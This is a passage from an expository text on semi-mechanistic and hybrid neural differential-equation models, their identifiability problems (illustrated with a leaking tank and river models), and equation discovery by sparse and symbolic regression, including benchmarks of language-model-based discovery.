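A semi-mechanistic model keeps the known terms of an equation and learns the rest from data. The known terms look as readable as those of any mechanistic model. But training fits both parts together, so the network may learn some of the effects that the equation was supposed to describe. The model can then fit the data very well even though the equation's terms no longer match their labels.

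### Four places for the network

A universal differential equation has a network inside the equation, in place of a missing term. Suppose the tank's owner knows about the tap and the leak but suspects that water also leaves in some other way. The model is

dV/dt = p − kV + N(V)

where N is a small network that takes in the volume and returns a flow in litres per minute. The software solves the equation with its current k and N, compares the curve with the gauge readings, and adjusts k and the network's weights together. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, contrast this with a physics-informed network, which may violate its equation at the cost of a penalty. Here the equation always holds exactly, and the network is one of its terms.

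The equation still has terms for the tap and the leak. N has one input and one output, so a reader can plot it and see at which volumes the extra flow begins. This is much harder when the network has several inputs.

A network can instead supply the parameters of fixed equations. Ji, Song and colleagues (2025) did this for rivers around the world in *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*. Their network generates parameters for HBV, a standard model of how a landscape stores and releases rain. Such models are called differentiable because the software can trace how a small change in any weight alters the predicted river flow. HBV calculates evaporation and baseflow (the part of a river's flow that comes from groundwater) separately, so a reader can inspect each one. Ji and colleagues report that in some regions the share of rain returning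 to the air changed by about 20 per cent between 2001 and 2020.

River gauges provide a partial check on that result, because rain that doesn't evaporate mostly ends up in the river. For large, fairly natural rivers, the model explained more than 40 per cent of the variation in how the ratio of river flow to rainfall had changed, while the established global models mostly explained less than 13 per cent. The baseflow figures are harder to check because a gauge records only the total flow, so they depend more heavily on HBV's equations being right.

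NeuralGCM, a weather and climate model from Google, combines conventional equations of fluid motion with a neural network. The equations move air and heat around the globe, and the network calculates how clouds, radiation and other processes too small for the model's grid change the wind, temperature and moisture in each column of air. The network replaces the hand-written parameterisations used in older climate models. A reader can still read the large-scale equations, and the network's output has a unit and a location. But that output is a combined total, so a reader can't separate the effect of clouds from that of radiation.

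The network can also represent how the measurement depends on the system. Biologists often track a protein by the brightness of a fluorescent marker, without knowing exactly how brightness depends on the amount of protein. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, study models in which the form of the equation is known and a network represents the unknown measurement function. All the terms of the equation keep their meaning, although the data may not determine their parameters.

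### One set of readings, many models

Suppose that the leak is in fact the only way out of the tank, so the true equation is dV/dt = p − 0.1V. Training the universal differential equation might give k = 0.1 and N = 0. It might equally well give k = 0.3 and N = 0.2V, because

p − 0.3V + 0.2V = p − 0.1V

These two models predict the same volume at every moment, for every starting volume and tap setting, so taking more gauge readings would not distinguish them, even if the gauge were perfect.

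Now someone plugs half of the hole, and the modeller represents this by halving the leak coefficient. With the tap at 2 litres a minute, the first model settles at 40 litres, as before. The second becomes

dV/dt = 2 − 0.15V + 0.2V = 2 + 0.05V

Here the volume never settles, because the fuller the tank is, the faster it fills. In fact any k fits the original readings, as long as N = (k − 0.1)V. Starting from 20 litres, the forecasts after the change are:

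| Fitted k | Learned term N | Volume ten minutes after halving k | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1V | 20.0 litres | 20 litres |
| 0.05 | −0.05V | 23.5 litres | 26.7 litres |
| 0.1 | 0 | 27.9 litres | 40 litres |
| 0.15 | 0.05V | 33.3 litres | 80 litres |
| 0.3 | 0.2V | 58.9 litres | grows without limit |

A reader who plotted N for the bottom row would probably be suspicious, because that N describes water appearing from nowhere. But the model with k = 0.05 looks like a reasonable tank with two equal leaks.

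All five models still predict the same effect from changing the tap. If someone opens it to 3 litres a minute, each model settles at 30 litres, because they differ only in how they divide the outflow between the leak and N. Van Aalst and colleagues note that this kind of ambiguity matters most when an intervention targets the mechanistic part. They cite work by Giampiccolo and co-authors in which hybrid models produced similar curves with different, and sometimes incorrect, values of the mechanistic parameters.

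### What perfect data would determine

The tank is an instance of a general result. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, extend the idea of structural identifiability from parameters to functions. An unknown function is identifiable if any two versions of the model that give the same perfect measurements must contain the same function. They consider a single measured variable X that obeys

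dX/dt = f(X) + g(X; θ)

where f is unknown and g has a known form with at least one unknown parameter θ. If f₁ and θ₁ fit the data, then so does any other value θ₂ combined with

f₂(X) = f₁(X) + g(X; θ₁) − g(X; θ₂)

The learned function makes up for whatever changes in the known term, so the data determine only the sum of the two.

A neural ordinary differential equation, which learns the whole right-hand side as one function with no known terms, would determine that same sum. Loman and colleagues prove that if every state variable is measured, perfect data determine this function. They conclude that in cases like the tank, the hybrid "contributes no mechanistic knowledge at all". Their result assumes perfect data, but with a few noisy readings, a roughly correct equation may still help to fill the gaps between them. Even then, the fitted k would not be evidence about the hole.

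The ambiguity has limits, however. In an oscillator with position X and velocity U, the acceleration might be f(X) − aX − cU, where f is an unknown force learned by the network. The network can compensate for a change in the stiffness a, because f also depends on position, but not for a change in the damping c, because f does not take velocity as an input. In the tank, the network can compensate only by adding a straight line through zero. If the tank had a second hole in the side at the 15-litre mark, N would bend at 15 litres in every equally good fit, so a reader could trust the bend even without trusting the slope.

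A parameter is also easier to recover if it appears in a second equation. Let the hole drain into a lower tank, while N describes water leaving the upper tank by another route:

dV/dt = p − kV + N(V)

dW/dt = kV − hW

If someone measures both volumes while they are changing, the second equation determines k and h, because N does not appear in it. The first equation then determines N.

Knowing where the learned term must be zero can also restore identifiability. Loman and colleagues show this with the squirrels and foxes. They keep the breeding and death terms but replace both interaction terms with unknown functions, which would generally make the model ambiguous. But foxes can eat squirrels only when both are present, so both functions must be zero if either species is absent. Without foxes, only the breeding term ax is left in the squirrels' equation, so the data determine a. If researchers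 count both species, they can recover every parameter and both functions. The hole at the 15-litre mark would help in the same way, because it can't leak while the water is below it.

The modeller can also avoid the problem by learning the entire outflow as one function:

dV/dt = p − Q(V)

If the inflow is known, the data determine Q at every volume they cover. If all the water leaves through the hole, halving Q represents plugging half of it. With Q halved, the model correctly predicts 80 litres for a tank that follows Torricelli's law, where the linear equation predicted 40, as long as the training data reach 80 litres. In simulated chemical reaction networks, Loman and Baker similarly found that learning a poorly understood process as a function could prevent the errors caused by choosing the wrong simple formula.

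### Choosing what to measure

Sometimes the choice of measurement decides whether a function can be recovered. In one of the examples that Loman and colleagues give, two quantities stimulate each other's production and decay at unknown rates c and b:

dX/dt = f(Y) − cX

dY/dt = X − bY

Since f depends on Y, it seems natural to measure Y. The second equation gives X = dY/dt + bY, and substituting this into the first gives

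d²Y/dt² = −(c + b) dY/dt + f(Y) − cbY

Measurements of Y therefore determine only the sum c + b and the combination f(Y) − cbY. For example, changing the rates from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.5 keeps their sum at 1.1 but raises their product from 0.24 to 0.30. Adding 0.06Y to f cancels the difference. Measuring X instead determines both rates and the function, if f is not a straight line and meets some mild conditions. Loman and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. The functions recovered in the 25 best fits agreed with the true one when the data came from X, but varied widely when the data came from Y.

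The production and decay example in their paper on unknown gauges has the same form as the tank equation. In terms of the tank, the gauge has a needle but no numbers, and the needle always moves in one direction as the volume rises. If the inflow is known, ideal data determine both the leak rate and the gauge. If the inflow is unknown, the data still determine the leak rate, but not the inflow or the scale of the gauge. If the tap is shut, so the tank only drains, the data determine neither the leak rate nor the gauge. For example, a tank that leaks at 0.1 per minute and has a gauge proportional to volume gives the same readings as one that leaks at 0.2 per minute and has a gauge proportional to the square root of volume.

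Loman and colleagues explain that an unknown gauge distorts the volume scale but not the time scale. Near the settled level, even a distorted gauge is almost linear, so the needle's remaining distance halves about every 7 minutes, as the water's does. That gives k = 0.1. A draining tank doesn't provide this information because it has no settled level above zero.

### Rivers fitted with the wrong equations

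A network that supplies parameters can compensate for a bad equation more easily if it can change them every day. The tank's outflow is kV, where V is the volume of water in the tank. If the tank holds 20 litres and the recorded outflow is 3 litres a minute, the network can set k to 0.15. If the recorded outflow is 1 litre a minute the next day, at the same volume, it can set k to 0.05. The equation then does little more than track the amount of water.

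Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested how far this can go, using records from 669 river basins in Great Britain. Their network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier days. It supplied daily parameters to one of three sets of equations:

- A standard model with separate stores for snow, soil water, fast runoff, interflow (water moving sideways through the soil) and baseflow.
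- A single bucket, which is almost the leaking tank, with rain as the inflow and evaporation as an extra loss.
- A deliberately absurd model, which they called "NonSense". Water entered the slow groundwater store first and reached the upper soil last.

They scored river flow predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average flow. They also compared the water in each model's soil store with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions. The table gives medians across the basins for years outside the training period.

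| Equations | River flow score, equations alone | River flow score, with network | Soil moisture correlation, with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM only) | | 0.87 | 0.90, using a trained probe |

The network made up for nearly all the processes missing from the single bucket. With the network added, even the absurd model beat the standard equations alone in 60 per cent of the basins. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore advise against choosing between sets of equations for such a hybrid based on its predictions of river flow.

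The last column weakens a common defence of hybrids, that they produce sensible values for quantities they weren't trained on, such as soil moisture. The absurd model did almost as well as the standard one. Soil moisture largely follows rain and evaporation, which all the models receive as inputs. ERA5-Land also relies on a simulation, so a model can agree with it without agreeing with measurements in the soil.

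The standard equations kept some of their meaning. The hybrid's soil store had a correlation of 0.96 with that of the standard model running alone, so the network seems to have used it much as intended. The parameters also gave clues about what the network was compensating for. In one basin, some parameters rose and fell with the seasons, which is physically plausible. In another, where the network had improved the score much more, most of them jumped rapidly, which the researchers attribute to gaps in the equations.

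### How hard the network has to work

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, turned this clue into a measurement. If the equations are right, their parameters should be constant and the network should have little to do. They therefore measured how much the network varies, using entropy:

H = −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx

Here q(x) is the probability density of the values that a quantity takes over time. The entropy is very low when the quantity barely changes and high when it varies over its whole range.

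The first test used artificial rivers, with flow calculated from real rainfall and evaporation records using a single store S and an outflow of S^1.2/24. A hybrid with the correct equations recovered the right parameters and kept them almost constant. When the equations wrongly made the outflow proportional to S, the network varied the parameters to compensate. When the equations contained an unnecessary threshold, the network set it to zero. All of these hybrids fitted the river flow almost perfectly, so only the parameters showed the difference.

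Entropies are hard to compare between models with different numbers of parameters. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states instead, the numbers it carries from one day to the next, and used an LSTM without equations as the reference. If adding equations lowers the entropy, they count the equations as helpful.

The results for real rivers were mixed. The paper examined five basins where all the hybrids predicted well. In three of them, the LSTM alone had the lowest entropy. In another, all three sets of equations lowered the entropy, including the absurd one. In the last, basin 73014, the absurd equations gave the lowest entropy, and the standard ones raised it above that of the LSTM alone. The paper concludes that, across the British rivers, performance depends mostly on the network and the equations often add little or make prediction harder.

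The parameters for basin 73014 show how the network compensated for the absurd design. It held the level of the groundwater store nearly constant, so water passed straight through. It also made the capacity of the soil store follow the amount of water already in it, so any new water spilled over at once. As a result, the model behaved like a single bucket with a delay. A diagram of the equations would still show three stores in the wrong order, so a reader would need to plot the parameters and the stores over time to see what the model was doing.

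Low entropy may therefore mean only that the equations are easy for the network to work around, so it doesn't show that they are true. Entropy also depends on scale, so halving the range of every hidden state lowers it, even if larger output weights leave the predictions unchanged. It seems more useful for deciding which hybrids to inspect than for ranking theories about a river.

### Narrowing the choice

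The simplest remedy is to restrict what the network can do. If N in the tank can only remove water, k can't be more than 0.1, and the forecasts for the half-plugged hole narrow to between 20 and 40 litres. Loman and Baker found that building such knowledge into the network, for instance by requiring a function always to rise, can make it substantially easier to identify. For rivers, a modeller could forbid daily changes in the parameters. This may not make predictions much worse, since daily parameters did only slightly better than fixed ones in a study of American rivers by Feng and co-authors, cited by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues.

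Another approach is to penalise the network for doing too much. Singh, Falkiewicz and Kalousis (2025), in *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics*, warn that a flexible network can override the physics, and cite earlier work by Takeishi and Kalousis which found that a penalty of this kind is necessary. The method in the 2025 paper looks for the smallest change to the physics model's output that makes it match the data. On a simulated pendulum with a missing term, the hybrid had about a ninth the error of a black-box network trained the same way.

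A preference for small corrections can still give the wrong answer. Suppose evaporation removes 0.02V litres of water a minute from the tank, in addition to the leak of 0.1V. The smallest learned term that fits is N = 0, with k = 0.12, so k includes evaporation as well as the leak. Halving k to predict the effect of plugging half the hole then gives a final volume of 2/0.06, or about 33 litres. The tank would actually settle at 2/0.07, or about 29 litres, because plugging half the hole would reduce the leak to 0.05V but leave evaporation at 0.02V.

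Modellers can measure how much ambiguity is left under whatever restrictions they choose. For a parameter, Loman and Baker use a profile likelihood. They fix the parameter at each of several values in turn, refit everything else, including the network, and record how well the model fits. For the original tank, the result would be a flat line, since N can make up for any k. A sharp peak would mean that the data favour a narrow range of values.

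For a learned function, Loman and Baker train an ensemble of models from different random starting points and keep those that fit well, typically between 100 and 200. As with other ensembles, disagreement among the models shows that the data do not determine the function, but agreement is only weak evidence that they do. Because Loman and Baker used simulated data, they could require each model to fit at least as well as the true parameters do. Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations*, offer a rule that does not require knowing the true parameters, which is to discard a model if a statistical test shows that it fits significantly worse than the best one found.

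Van Aalst and colleagues recommend that the ensemble also include models that give the learned term different inputs or add a possible hidden variable. A network that receives only the current state can't represent a delayed effect, even after repeated retraining.

The ensemble can also help choose the next experiment, because the most useful experiment is one whose result the models disagree about. Opening the tank's tap would not help, since all the models predict 30 litres. Plugging half of the hole would tell the five models in the table apart within ten minutes, even with a gauge accurate only to half a litre. Catching the leak in a bucket would also work.

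If the problem is uninformative data and not the form of the model, experiments under new conditions may be enough. In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) kept one known equation of a simulated oscillator and replaced the other with a network with 33 adjustable parameters. When the network was trained on one experiment, its least certain parameter had a confidence interval of 881 per cent. Splitting the same amount of data between two experiments with different starting points reduced the widest interval to 278 per cent. Removing small, uncertain parameters and refitting the rest reduced it to 84 per cent.

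The last reduction is less impressive than it looks, because removing a parameter assumes that it is exactly zero, and that assumption alone tends to narrow the other intervals. Loman and Baker consider these intervals uninformative for network weights, because different weights can produce the same function. Narrow intervals are still somewhat reassuring, but wide ones do not prove that the function is uncertain.

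Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto make a stronger case for small networks by comparing predictions. In a version of the oscillator with no known equation, a network with 1,362 parameters had errors of 12 to 14 per cent from a new starting point, while one with 32 parameters had errors of about 4 per cent. But they trained the small network differently, so its size may not explain the whole difference.

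### Imposing a general form and learning the details

The rivers show what can happen when a flexible network controls a rigid set of equations. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, divided the work differently. They imposed a general form that many physical systems share and let small networks learn the details of each system. Simplifying their notation slightly, the form is

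dz/dt = L∇E(z) − σDz + Bu

Here z is the state, E is a learned energy, and ∇E lists how the energy changes with each part of the state. D selects the parts of the state that friction can damp, σ is the learned strength of the friction, and Bu is an outside force.

The first term conserves energy because the matrix L is antisymmetric. For a weight on a spring with position x and velocity v, the energy in suitable units is (x² + v²)/2. The first term gives dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x, so the energy changes at the rate x·v + v·(−x) = 0. Friction adds −σv to the second equation, so the energy falls at the rate σv². Since σ is the square of a learned number, it can't be negative, and friction can't add energy to the spring.

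They supplied L, the place where friction acts and the route by which outside forces enter. They also restricted the energy to forms that keep the system from flying apart. Finally, for each physical quantity θ that somebody might want to change, such as gravity or electric charge, they supplied the way it enters the equation:

θ g(z) + h(z)

The model learned the functions g and h, the energy, the strength of the friction, and how strongly the parts of the system affect each other.

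They tested this on three simulated systems: charged particles exchanging energy with electromagnetic waves in a ring-shaped cavity, particles and fields on a grid, and shallow water. The models had roughly 9,000 parameters. Training runs lasted 500 steps, or 200 for the water. The stability tests lasted 50,000 steps, 100 times as long as the training runs, or 250 times for the water. For comparison, they also trained an unstructured network of similar size and versions of their own model that lacked one imposed part. In the table, these incomplete versions learned the effect of charge or gravity as a black box instead of using the supplied form.

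| Test | Full model | Unstructured network | Model without the supplied form for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that stayed bounded for 50,000 steps, cavity | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Runs that responded correctly to a reversed charge, cavity | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Runs that responded correctly to a reversed charge, grid | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Error after gravity rose from 1.0 to 1.5, water | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2,500 | 1.06 |

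Long-term stability in the cavity required two of the imposed parts. Without the restriction on the energy, the model fitted the training data but eventually diverged. The version with a black box for charge, which kept that restriction, also diverged in most runs. In the real system, the force of the field on the particles and the effect of the particles on the field come from the same energy, so any energy lost by one is gained by the other. The black box learned the two effects separately, and a small mismatch between them added energy on every cycle. Using two different values of k in the equations for the connected tanks would create or destroy water in the same way.

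A run can stay bounded and still be inaccurate. In the cavity, the full model's energy was wrong by 5 to 12 per cent in the worst cases.

The researchers also checked for the problem that made the tank's leak coefficient unreliable, where one part of the model reproduces an effect that another part is meant to represent. A single model learned a friction strength of 0.481 for a cavity where the true value was 0.5, and 0.000012 for one with no friction. They then fixed the friction at wrong values and retrained everything else, much as in a profile likelihood. The model fitted best at the true value, so the learned energy could not make up for the missing friction.

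A wrong structure was visible here too, in the model's error. When the researchers gave the model an energy formula too simple for the system, the smallest error it could reach rose by a factor of about 10,000. The learned parts had much less freedom to compensate for such a mistake than the network in the river hybrids, which could adjust the parameters every day.

### Interventions outside the supplied form

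Wang and colleagues argue that their model can predict the effect of changing θ as long as θ enters through the supplied form and the learned g and h are correct for the states the system visits. In the cavity, the model performed about equally well at charges of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 after training only at a charge of 1. Adding data from a charge of 1.5 to the training set made no measurable difference.

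Supplying the form of the equation is not always enough, because the data must also separate g from h. If the tank is modelled as dV/dt = p g(V) + h(V) and trained only with the tap at 2, the correct functions, g = 1 and h = −0.1V, fit no better than g = 1 + 0.05V and h = −0.2V. With the tap at 3, the correct model settles at 30 litres and the other at 60, so training data from a second tap setting would distinguish them. In the cavity, the rest of the imposed structure had probably already separated the two functions, which would explain why a second charge added nothing.

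The model failed when the researchers changed a quantity without having given the model the formula that contains it. One such quantity was the width of the particles, which appears inside a bell-shaped curve, and another was the exponent in the formula for the water's pressure. Changing the width multiplied the error by 111 in the cavity but only by 7 on the grid, below the tenfold increase that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for failure. Changing the exponent multiplied the error by about a billion. Models that were given the missing formula succeeded in each case, so the task was learnable.

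The tank has the same limitation. If its outflow is 2(V/20)^γ litres a minute and all the records come from a leak with γ = 1, the records contain no information about what would happen at γ = ½, which is Torricelli's law. Someone has to supply the formula or collect data from a tank with a different kind of leak.

Wang and colleagues' model still returns a prediction for such interventions, and the prediction is wrong, so their statement that the model "refuses" them is misleading. A user has to know which forms the modeller supplied to know which predictions to ignore.

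All three systems were also simulations, so the researchers could look up the correct general form before imposing it. They list this as a limitation, and also that a user must supply much of the structure by hand. Nobody can look up the correct equations for a river basin, and even the standard ones made prediction harder in some of the British rivers.

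## Recovering equations from data

When nobody knows the equation for a system, an algorithm can search the measurements for one. The result is a formula that a person can write down, whereas a reader can usually only plot the learned term of a hybrid model. Sparse regression chooses a few terms from a list the modeller supplies. Symbolic regression builds formulas from smaller pieces, such as plus signs and square roots.

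### Choosing terms from a list

The best-known form of sparse regression is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016. Suppose the tank starts empty with the tap running at 2 litres a minute, and an observer who knows nothing about the tap or the hole reads the gauge every minute.

1. Estimate the rate of change at each reading. The gauge shows 6.594 litres after four minutes and 9.024 after six, so the rate at five minutes is about (9.024 − 6.594)/2 = 1.215 litres a minute.
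2. List some candidate terms, here 1, V and V².
3. Find the numbers a, b and c for which a + bV + cV² comes closest to the estimated rates.
4. Delete any term with a negligible coefficient and fit the rest again.

With perfect readings, the fit gives 2.003 − 0.1002V and a coefficient of zero for V². The small errors come from estimating rates across two-minute gaps. As the gaps shrink, the result approaches 2 − 0.1V.

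As with fitting p and k, readings from the settled tank are not enough. The volume is always 20 litres and the rate is always zero, so the only constraint on the coefficients is a + 20b + 400c = 0. Both 2 − 0.1V and 2 − 0.005V² satisfy this. So does dV/dt = 0, which a method that favours few terms would choose because it has none. Under that equation, a bucket of water poured into the tank would stay there forever. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) builds a test of this problem for discovery programs. It keeps one law fixed and changes how the law is observed, so that the data determine the answer in one case but not in the other.

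SINDy can also return only combinations of the terms on its list. Suppose the tank follows Torricelli's law and drains 2 litres a minute when it holds 20 litres. The correct equation is dV/dt = 2 − 0.447√V, but the list has no square root. Choosing the coefficients to match the true rates at 5, 12.5 and 20 litres gives

dV/dt = 1.478 − 0.1027V + 0.00144V²

Between 5 and 20 litres, this equation gives the outflow to within about 1 per cent. Outside that range it is badly wrong. It predicts that an empty tank would still leak 0.52 litres a minute and that the leak would never exceed 2.35 litres a minute. With the tap opened to 3 litres a minute, it therefore predicts that the tank would fill without limit, when the volume would really settle at 45 litres.

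Fitting the same list to a different range can expose this mistake. Matching the rates at 20, 50 and 80 litres shrinks the coefficient of V² to an eighth of its former value, while the coefficient of √V in the correct equation stays at 0.447. *LegoSR* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar check by fitting each candidate equation separately to four parts of the data and reporting how much the coefficients vary.

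### Noise and small terms

Estimating rates magnifies errors in the readings. If each gauge reading can be wrong by 0.1 litres, the rate in step 1 can be wrong by 0.1 litres a minute, which is as large as the true rate when the tank holds 19 litres. The problem is worse for equations with second or third derivatives, because each further derivative means taking differences again.

In LegoSR, a language model chooses among seven search methods and combines their results. Mao and colleagues illustrate the noise problem with the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water:

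∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x − 0.0025 ∂³u/∂x³

With 1 per cent noise added to the data, sparse regression with eight candidate terms kept several false ones, and could not remove them without also removing the third-derivative term, whose coefficient is tiny. The same problem could arise with the tank. A term 0.001V² changes the flow by 0.4 litres a minute when the tank holds 20 litres. That is a fifth of the leak, though the term's coefficient is a hundredth of the leak's.

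The language model then switched to a genetic search, which found the right two terms but with coefficients about 28 per cent too low. Solving that equation forward in time gave waves that differed from the data by 28.9 per cent, far more than the noise could cause. Fitting a neural network to the noisy data and taking the derivatives from its smooth output solved the problem. The best of five searches done this way came within 0.5 per cent of the true coefficients.

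### Building formulas from pieces

Symbolic regression doesn't need a list of complete terms. It searches over formulas that combine variables and numbers using operations such as +, × and √. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, write the usual goal as minimising

average error + λ × length

where λ sets how much error a shorter formula may cost. Suppose somebody has measured the outflow of the Torricelli tank at 5, 10, 15 and 20 litres, and counts every number, variable and operation towards a formula's length. Three candidates then score as follows, with lower scores better:

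| Formula for the outflow | Mean squared error | Length | Score, λ = 0.01 | Score, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1135V | 0.085 | 3 | 0.115 | 0.385 |
| 0.447√V | about 0 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.400 |
| 0.522 + 0.1027V − 0.00144V² | 0.00003 | 11 | 0.110 | 1.100 |

The correct law scores best when λ is 0.01, but the straight line does when λ is 0.1. Because the four measurements don't determine λ, many programs report the best formula of each length and let the user choose.

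The number of possible formulas grows at least exponentially with the number of operations, so trying them all is practical only for short formulas. Genetic programming, which the widely used program PySR relies on, keeps a population of formulas, favours those that fit well, and swaps pieces between them. Other programs train a transformer on a large collection of formulas and their data to predict a formula directly, or use a language model to generate candidates.

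### Distilling a network into a formula

The data for symbolic regression can also come from a trained network. In distillation, a researcher feeds the network many inputs, records its outputs, and searches for a formula that reproduces them. The network can supply as many points as the search needs, and its outputs are usually smoother than the original measurements. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks make this easier because they consist of adjustable curves, each of which symbolic regression can replace with a formula.

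A distilled formula describes the network, including its mistakes. Distillation produced the five strange force laws from the orbit-predicting transformer. In the hybrid tank model with k = 0.3, distilling the learned term would give exactly 0.2V, a simple formula that adds water with no physical source.

A recovered equation may also be too long to read. *MorphingNet* (2026) uses a network that is itself a formula, so no accuracy is lost in converting one to the other. On noise-free data it fitted 97 per cent of 130 standard problems almost perfectly. But the typical formula had 59 operations and 216 constants before a further step to recover a simpler structure.

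### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Many standard test problems come from textbooks, so a program's developers may already know the answers, or a language model's training data may contain them. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 formulas and published only data from them. PySR recovered 29 per cent of the formulas, and gplearn, another genetic program, recovered 5 per cent. Three other well-known programs recovered essentially none. All the programs ran with their default settings, so an expert might have got better results from them. On a public set of physics formulas, PySR found nearly all of those with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13.

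Their definition of success is also generous in that a formula counts as recovered even if it differs from the true one by an added constant or a constant factor. For the tank, 5 − 0.1V would count as recovering 2 − 0.1V, although its inflow is wrong and it predicts that the volume settles at 50 litres instead of 20.

Counting good fits as successes is an even looser standard, because a formula can fit the data without being the correct one. On a set of 12 short formulas, *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) reports that its program and PySR fitted the data equally often, but its program found the exact formula for 75 per cent of the set and PySR for 8.3 per cent.

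Estimates of the effect of noise vary widely. Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR's recovery rate declines steadily as noise increases, but *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) reports that it falls close to zero with any noise. Recovery falls partly because programs that search for a low error start fitting the noise. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) reports that Operon, a genetic program, solved 86.4 per cent of 14 problems about systems that change over time without noise and 5.0 per cent with 10 per cent noise. On the physics formulas, Operon's equations also grew from 70 to 89 pieces as the noise increased.

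Prior knowledge of the likely formulas helps a great deal in recovering them. The program in *Func-JEPA* (2026) recovered 62 to 76 per cent of formulas exactly from 64 data points, depending on the noise, while six other methods recovered at most 6 per cent under noise. The test formulas came from the same families as the program's training formulas, with simple fractions as constants. The program's typical mistake was to round a constant to the wrong fraction.

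Mao and colleagues tested LegoSR on ordinary formulas and on differential equations. The table shows the share of problems LegoSR solved in at least one of three runs.

| Type of problem | No noise | 1% noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 ordinary formulas | 48.5% | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| 40 equations for change over time | 77.5% | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| 25 equations for change over space and time | 100% | 84% | 84% |

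Together, the seven search methods solved 80 per cent of the problems in the last group at 1 per cent noise and 68 per cent at 5 per cent noise, even after experts had tuned them using the correct answers. The language model did better, partly because it could combine terms from several failed searches. But many of these equations are famous, and a language model might recognise one from a few of its terms, even though the researchers had removed the names.

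In *LLM-SRBench* (2025), Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent such recognition by rearranging 111 known physics problems to solve for a different variable and adding invented terms to familiar equations to create 128 new problems. The best systems found the correct equation, apart from the values of its constants, for 31.5 per cent of the rearranged problems and 28.1 per cent of the new ones. These systems used language models that were small by 2026 standards. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), which also used small models, the best system solved 12.66 per cent of the problems with invented terms and PySR solved 5.17 per cent.

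It is unclear how much of such a score comes from the language model's scientific knowledge. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) found that a conventional search with a suitable list of terms could account for part of the score, and that adding a language model's suggestions changed the final score only slightly.

Newer models do better when they can choose their own measurements. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added new terms to published laws from 118 research problems and let 14 language models choose measurements from a simulator that followed the altered law. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42 per cent of the problems, but the average across the models was 12 to 13 per cent. The models found the published part much more often, in 92 per cent of attempts when all of them could recall it from memory and in 61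 per cent when none could. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models found the published part but none found the added terms.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, gave language models a running record of their hypotheses and the evidence for each. On altered laws of physics, the best model's overall success rate rose from 66.5 to 72.1 per cent, but it still recovered only 16.7 per cent of the hardest laws when they were part of a complex system. In about a quarter of its attempts without the record, a weaker model made claims that its measurements did not support. In about a sixth, it kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence against it.

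A good fit to real data is also poor evidence that a formula makes scientific sense. Huang and colleagues checked pairs of formulas for the same problem against requirements from the scientific literature. The better-fitting formula met more of the requirements in only 53.6 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

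### What a short equation explains

Recovering a formula exactly does not establish what it explains. Rowan and Doostan list 16 papers on equation discovery and symbolic regression, all of which treat sparsity, meaning a short formula made of familiar functions, as a mark of interpretability. Only two also require an understanding of the mechanism. Rowan and Doostan argue that sparsity is neither necessary nor sufficient for interpretability.

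They imagine an experiment on a beam fixed at one end. Someone pushes on the free end with a force F, measures how far it moves, u, and fits

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

An engineer would recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as stiffening at large displacements, because engineers already know about both effects. If F were instead the hours a student spends preparing for a test and u the student's score relative to the average, the equation would be just as short, but nobody would know what its terms represent.

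Their next example is an equation for the concentration c of a substance in a moving fluid:

∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0

After the rate of change, the terms describe the flow carrying the substance along, the substance spreading out, and a chemical reaction. The last term is short but matches no known process. Rowan and Doostan address the possible objection that it is unfamiliar because it is unphysical. They reply that if we can interpret only the terms we already know to be meaningful, we have ruled out discovering anything new.

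To show that a model can be interpretable without being sparse, Rowan and Doostan use a published formula for the energy stored in a stretched material, which researchers obtained by simplifying a neural network. The formula contains the logarithm of a product of exponential expressions raised to powers such as 1.314 and 0.515, and a reader can't tell how it behaves by looking at it. Rowan and Doostan still consider it interpretable because the whole expression represents the stored energy, and they would say the same of an ordinary neural network in its place.

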